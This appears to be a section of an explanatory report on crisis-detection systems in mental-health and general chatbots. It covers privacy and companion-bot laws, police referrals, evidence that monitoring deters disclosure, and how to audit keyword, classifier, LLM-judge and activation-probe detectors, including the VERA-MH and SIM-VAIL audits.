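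The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing users' data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. This power is most useful when a company has made a clear promise, which is one reason to state publicly the limits on how data will be used.

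State laws go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data using algorithms or machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data, unless it is necessary for a service the user has requested, and separate consent to share it. It is arguable whether crisis detection is a necessary part of a chatbot service. Users can sue over violations of the act. California also extends its medical confidentiality law to apps marketed as offering mental health services, which could include a chatbot like Ash but not a general one.

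Some laws push operators towards more detection. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An operator there may have to look for signs of crisis while also limiting what it does with the results.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted this with a human therapist's duty to report a patient who is a danger to themselves, though some US states allow therapists to break confidentiality in such cases without requiring it.

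In its later statements, OpenAI has neither repeated nor withdrawn this policy. Its current help page doesn't mention the exception for teenagers that it was considering in September 2025. The page describes trained reviewers and notices to parents, but no police referrals for self-harm.

OpenAI has since become more willing to report threats against other people. In February 2026, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to a Canadian minister about an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 after an automated flag and human review, but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and would now refer such an account, even if the user never discussed a target, method or time.

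OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI gave the figure alongside new measures against violence and promised a fuller report for early 2027. The figure doesn't separate self-harm from threats to others. But if roughly 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as estimated earlier, even 200 self-harm referrals in three months would be a tiny fraction of cases.

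OpenAI's 2025 practice therefore appears to continue, at least as a general rule. It is still a weak guarantee for users, because OpenAI described its practice at the time without promising to continue it. Police can also request data themselves under the emergency provision described above. An operator that wants people to confide in its chatbot could state plainly when it will contact the police about self-harm and tell users before changing the rule.

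### Whether monitoring makes people less open

No published study appears to have measured whether crisis detection makes chatbot users hide suicidal thoughts. The angry reactions Futurism collected don't show whether it does, since people may complain about monitoring without changing what they tell the chatbot. Research in other settings suggests the effect could be large.

The most relevant figures come from *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), which compared how US soldiers returning from Iraq answered the same mental health questions in the army's routine screening and in an anonymous survey. The soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey. They may have feared for their careers, a worry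 most chatbot users don't have, but chatbot users may know less about who will see their answers.

In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk about Suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber studied 66 psychotherapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% gave practical consequences as a reason, most often being sent to hospital against their will. This suggests that users may care more about what a flag can lead to than about the detector itself. If so, a flag that leads to a banner would discourage fewer people from mentioning suicidal thoughts than one that could lead to a police visit.

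People seem to be more open when they think no human is listening. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Human review could reduce that openness, even if it happens only after the detector flags a conversation.

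School monitoring provides evidence of how people respond when they know software is reading what they write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, 58% of pupils whose schools used monitoring software agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because of the monitoring. The survey relied on self-reports and wasn't specifically about suicide. Unlike pupils, who can't easily switch to another system, chatbot users can move to a service with no detector or run an open model at home.

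An operator could test the effect without hiding the detector from anyone. It could randomly give new users one of two accurate explanations, for example one that begins with who can read flagged chats and one that begins with what help users might receive, and compare how often each group discloses suicidal thoughts. The comparison would need very many users because disclosures are rare, and it would have to use only group totals so that the study didn't create another list of suicidal people.

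## Making the detector open to audit

An operator that deletes crisis records to protect users also deletes evidence that an auditor would need to check the detector. The auditor, whether the operator's own staff, an outside firm or a regulator, must be able to rerun a past decision, find out why the detector made it, measure errors for different groups and languages, and notice when performance changes.

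| | Keyword system | Text classifier | LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to rerun a decision | The text and that day's list | The text and the saved classifier | The text, the instructions, the settings and the same model | Everything the chatbot was processing, the same chatbot model and the saved probe |
| Best evidence of the reason | The matching phrase | Change in score when words are removed | Answers to narrow questions | Token scores, learned features, or change in score when words are removed |
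| Groups and languages | Needs a list for each language | Probably weak where training examples are scarce | Depends on how well the judge's model knows the language | Depends on the chatbot's model and the probe's training examples |
| Most likely cause of a change | New slang | New topics or ways of writing | A new version of the judge's model | Any update to the chatbot |

### Rerunning a past decision

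A keyword system always gives the same result for the same text and keyword list. A saved classifier is almost as easy to rerun, because it doesn't change until the operator retrains it.

An LLM judge's verdicts can vary from run to run, and a vendor may withdraw the model the judge was built on. Bentley and colleagues measured how consistently language models rate the safety of a chatbot's replies. Five runs of the same judge on the same 90 conversations agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98 depending on the model. Agreement among four different models was only 0.78. Replacing the judge's model will therefore probably change more verdicts than rerunning the old one.

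A probe is harder to rerun because its score depends on the exact version of the chatbot's model and on everything in the conversation's context, including hidden standing instructions and saved memories. Training determines what each number in the activations means, and further training can change it. The probe in the earlier worked example had weights of (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and a constant of −1.2, and it scored a message with activations (0.8, −0.2, 1.1) at 0.73. Suppose that after the model is updated, the same message produces activations of (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The unchanged probe now scores it at 0.51, so with a threshold of 0.7 it no longer flags the message.

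Saved activations would let an auditor repeat this arithmetic without the old chatbot. But the auditor would have to run the text through the old chatbot again to confirm that the activations came from that conversation. An operator that uses a probe should therefore keep each old version of the chatbot for as long as it keeps flags that someone may need to audit.

### Retesting after an update

A probe may need retesting when the chatbot's model is replaced or compressed to run faster, when its standing instructions are rewritten, or when it gains a memory feature, because any of these changes can alter the activations. Even a text classifier may need retesting if the updated chatbot asks different questions and users start to write differently in response.

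After each update, the operator should run a fixed set of labelled conversations through the old and new versions and compare sensitivity and false positive rates at the threshold in use. AUROC alone could hide a failure, as it did for the Gemma 3 probe. If the probe is the first stage of a cascade, the operator should also retest the second stage, because it will receive a different mix of messages.

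Suppose the set contains 200 crisis messages, of which the old version flagged 170 and the new one flags 160. An auditor who saw only these totals couldn't rule out chance. But if per-message results show that the new version missed 15 messages the old one flagged and flagged 5 the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The auditor can also read the 15 newly missed messages for a shared feature, such as a dialect or a kind of slang.

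*It is the journey not the destination* warns that fixed test sets lose their value once developers train on them. So an auditor should keep some test conversations that the developers never see.

### Whether outsiders can check a probe

Publishing a probe's weights would do little for outside researchers, because they can't compute the activations it needs as input without the chatbot's model. A company could publish a text classifier without releasing its chatbot, and anyone could then test the classifier on their own examples.

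That advantage disappears if the company keeps the classifier secret. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health couldn't find out why its crisis banner vanished, and they would have had the same problem whether the detector was a probe or a classifier.

An operator could instead let approved auditors submit invented conversations and receive the scores. This would work equally well for both designs. Auditors would not need access to the model to measure errors in each language or to test how deleting a word changes the score. To check that the live service uses the same detector, they could enter the same conversations through ordinary accounts and see whether the banner appears for those whose scores should trigger it.

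### Measuring errors by group and language

A good overall figure can hide poor performance for a smaller group. If a detector finds 90% of crises in English but 60% in Spanish, and nine in ten crises are in English and the rest in Spanish, its overall sensitivity is 87%.

Measuring the detector's sensitivity in Spanish takes a lot of data. With 50 real crises and a measured sensitivity of 80%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. At OpenAI's estimated rate of crisis messages, finding 50 by random sampling would take about 100,000 Spanish messages.

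Clinicians who speak each language could write equivalent messages instead, and the auditor could compare the detector's scores. This is much cheaper, but it may miss the ways people in a particular community talk about suicide. Comparing ethnic groups is harder because operators often don't know a user's ethnicity, and recording it would create more sensitive data. Operators could ask volunteers to give their ethnicity for a test.

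Simulated users don't solve the problem either. The current version of VERA-MH, the automated safety test for chatbots, gives its simulated users an age and a gender but no race, because the language model playing the user might fall back on stereotypes (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). Leaving race out avoids misleading results, but then the test can't be used to check whether a chatbot responds worse to some racial groups.

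### Finding out why the detector flagged a message

In a keyword system, the matching phrase fully explains why a message was flagged. An LLM judge can write an explanation that looks more helpful, but the reason it gives may not be what produced the verdict. Belli and colleagues say it is debatable whether such explanations can be trusted. They originally gave their judge the whole rubric at once and couldn't tell why it chose a rating. They switched to asking it up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, so an auditor can see which answer led to a poor rating.

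A probe's token scores show where the score rose. In the landlord example, they might peak at "Sunday". The activations at that word also reflect earlier sentences, so the word itself may not have caused the flag. To test this, the auditor could delete the earlier sentence about the dog and rerun the conversation. If the score at "Sunday" fell sharply, the probe was probably using that sentence.

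Learned features can show what kind of information raised the score. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations *a* as a sum of features:

*a* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *c* is a constant list, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how active the feature is. A linear probe's score before squeezing is *w* · *a* + *b*, so each feature contributes *f*ᵢ × (*w* · *d*ᵢ) to it. Suppose a flag's score before squeezing is 2.1, with 1.6 from a feature for unemployment, 0.9 from one for hopelessness, 0.1 from one for suicide plans and −0.5 from everything else. The auditor would have good reason to suspect that the probe flagged the person mainly because of unemployment.

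People name these features by reading the texts that activate them most, and the names can be wrong. The features also never reproduce the activations exactly, so they may leave part of the score unexplained.

#### How training data changes the features

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study from June 2026, used this method to examine how suicide classifiers represent risk factors. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of ALBERT, a small language model, one on the University of Maryland's Reddit posts and the other on 30% of those posts plus synthetic ones that ChatGPT had written to cover neglected topics.

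They then trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on the classifiers' final-layer activations. For each of 13 topics, they measured the cosine distance between the average feature activity for posts on that topic and the average for unrelated Reddit posts. A distance of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction, and a larger distance means the model represents the topic more distinctly. The table shows seven of the topics.

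| Topic | Trained on Reddit posts | Trained with added synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Anxiety | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Relationship problems | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Financial crisis | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Hopelessness | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Eleven of the 13 topics became more distinct with the added data. The original classifier barely separated posts about immigration or racism from ordinary Reddit posts, which suggests that it might miss suicidal people who write about those subjects. An auditor could use a result like this to decide which test messages to collect.

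The test may exaggerate the improvement. The topic posts were synthetic and the comparison posts came from real Reddit users, so a model trained on ChatGPT's writing could have separated them partly by style. Style can't fully explain the results, because hopelessness and unemployment became slightly less distinct. The study also didn't test whether the classifiers used these features in their decisions, or whether the second classifier made fewer mistakes about immigrants.

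The results also support retesting probes after a model is updated. Two copies of ALBERT represented the same topics very differently after training on different data, so a probe built for one could easily fail on the other. The researchers didn't test a probe this way, and ALBERT is far smaller than any current chatbot.

### Audits of the chatbot's replies

VERA-MH and a newer audit, SIM-VAIL, use simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people at risk. Clinicians have checked the ratings in both, but neither audit tests an operator's separate crisis detector.

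In the VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues, a judge built on GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another. It was less reliable on the worst replies. Across the four judge models, sensitivity to ratings of "high potential for harm" was 77% to 85%, so an automated audit would miss roughly a fifth of the replies with that rating.

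The clinicians judged that a chatbot had overlooked the danger in only 4 of 270 ratings, but in 144 they found that it hadn't properly checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The test may have made the danger too easy to notice, though. The clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user disclosed risk matched that user's instructions only 37% of the time, so the audit didn't reliably test users who hide their thoughts.

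VERA-MH scores only the text of the chatbot's replies, not pop-ups or referrals to human staff, so a company's crisis banner could stop working without affecting the chatbot's score. One of the five ratings is called "Detects Potential Risk", but Belli and colleagues warn against using it alone as a measure of detection accuracy.

SIM-VAIL, the framework in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covers more conditions. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining a vulnerability such as depression or psychosis with an aim such as getting approval for something risky, and tried to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots over up to ten turns. Three runs of each pairing of user and chatbot produced 810 conversations, and an LLM judge made more than 90,000 ratings of individual turns. The chatbots' worrying behaviour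 increased as conversations went on, and newer models generally showed less of it.

The table compares agreement in the two audits. SIM-VAIL's figures are correlations (*r*), which measure how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so they aren't directly comparable with VERA-MH's alphas.

| Comparison | VERA-MH | SIM-VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician with another | alpha 0.77 | *r* = 0.41 |
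| LLM judge with clinicians | alpha 0.81 | *r* = 0.49 |
| Different judge models | alpha 0.78 | *r* = 0.91 |

SIM-VAIL's judge matched a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician did, but this is an easy standard to meet because the clinicians agreed so weakly with each other. VERA-MH's training and rubric probably helped its clinicians agree. The two SIM-VAIL judge models agreed far better with each other (0.91) than the judge did with clinicians (0.49). This comparison is imperfect because the first figure is for whole conversations and the second is for single turns, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between language models as proof that they are right.

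According to the *Peer Review File* published with the study, the 27 clinicians who rated single turns joined only after the journal asked for stronger validation. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers used the chatbots through a programming interface, and that chatbots may behave differently in their own apps, where they can draw on memories of past chats. Another noted that gender, ethnicity and education affect how people express a condition.

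Operators could save quoted excerpts with the detector's scores, as SIM-VAIL's judge did. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), an earlier version of the SIM-VAIL paper by Weilnhammer and colleagues, describes this practice. An auditor can check whether an excerpt supports a rating without having to trust the judge's written reasoning.

### What the law makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and publish details of them online. It defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued. The office will post data from these reports.

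A referral count doesn't measure how well a detector works. Two million referrals could have gone mostly to people in crisis or mostly to people writing fiction, and the count excludes people in crisis whom the detector missed. The law also limits the annual report to the listed items, so an operator that wanted to disclose its error rates would have to publish them elsewhere.

Under New York's *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and must refer users to crisis services. The section doesn't require them to publish anything. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that all 12 state laws passed by September 2026 required detection protocols, but only some required companies to post them.

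Anthropic has published an undated protocol for Claude that describes the automated systems behind the helpline banner. These systems also look for requests for advice about someone else in distress, and Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates them. The table compares the protocol with what the two laws require.

| Information | California SB 243 | New York | Anthropic's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
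| General description of the protocol | Must be public | No duty to publish | Published |
| Number of crisis referrals | Annual report from July 2027 | Not required | Not given |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Not required | Not required | Not given |
| Results by group or language | Not required | Not required | Not given |
| Detector versions and thresholds | Not required | Not required | Not given |

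Anthropic's protocol therefore goes further than New York requires and provides the kind of description California asks for. But an outsider couldn't use it to rerun a decision, or even to tell whether the detector reads text or activations.

California has since passed a stricter law for children, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Starting in July 2027, the law requires operators to assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). This should prompt some retesting after major updates, though the law doesn't specifically require operators to measure their detectors' errors.

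Operators that admit children must publish a high-level safety policy and undergo independent audits, though the public may never see the results. The state's attorney general can request an audit report for cause, but its copy is confidential, according to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026). If an operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, even if it normally deletes chats sooner.

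### An audit record for one flag

None of these laws specifies what an operator should record about an individual flag. The record below is a made-up example for an adult user and a cascade that starts with a probe.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 7Q4-118 (a separate, restricted file links this number to the account) |
| Time and language | 9 March, 23:14, English |
| Chatbot | Model version 8.1, standing instructions version 44, no saved memories |
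| Probe | Version 3, layer 31, rolling mean over ten tokens |
| Text | Messages 1 to 14, stored encrypted until 7 June |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, with a threshold of 0.80 |
| Highest-scoring passage | Message 12, tokens 31 to 40 |
| LLM judge | Version 5, instructions version 9. Current suicidal thoughts: yes. Plan: unclear. Fiction: no. About someone else: no. |
| Action | Helpline banner at 23:14, then human review |
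| Reviewer | R17 at 23:41: agreed with the flag, passive ideation, no plan found |
| Outcome | User opened the helpline link but didn't answer a follow-up question; later outcome unknown |
| Rerun after update | 2 April, model version 8.2: score 0.64, no flag |

With this record and the stored text, an auditor could repeat the decision and check the passage that raised the score. In the rerun with the updated chatbot, the probe misses the conversation, even though a reviewer had agreed that the user was suicidal. The operator should retrain the probe, or at least adjust its threshold, before releasing the update.

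Records of flags don't include crises the detector missed, so the operator also needs to review some unflagged conversations. If 0.05% of messages show a crisis and the detector misses half of them, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain only two or three of the missed crises. The operator could find more by choosing messages that scored just below the threshold, or by using a second detector to pick candidates, as in the Ash audit. The review should still include some randomly chosen messages, to find crises that both detectors scored low.
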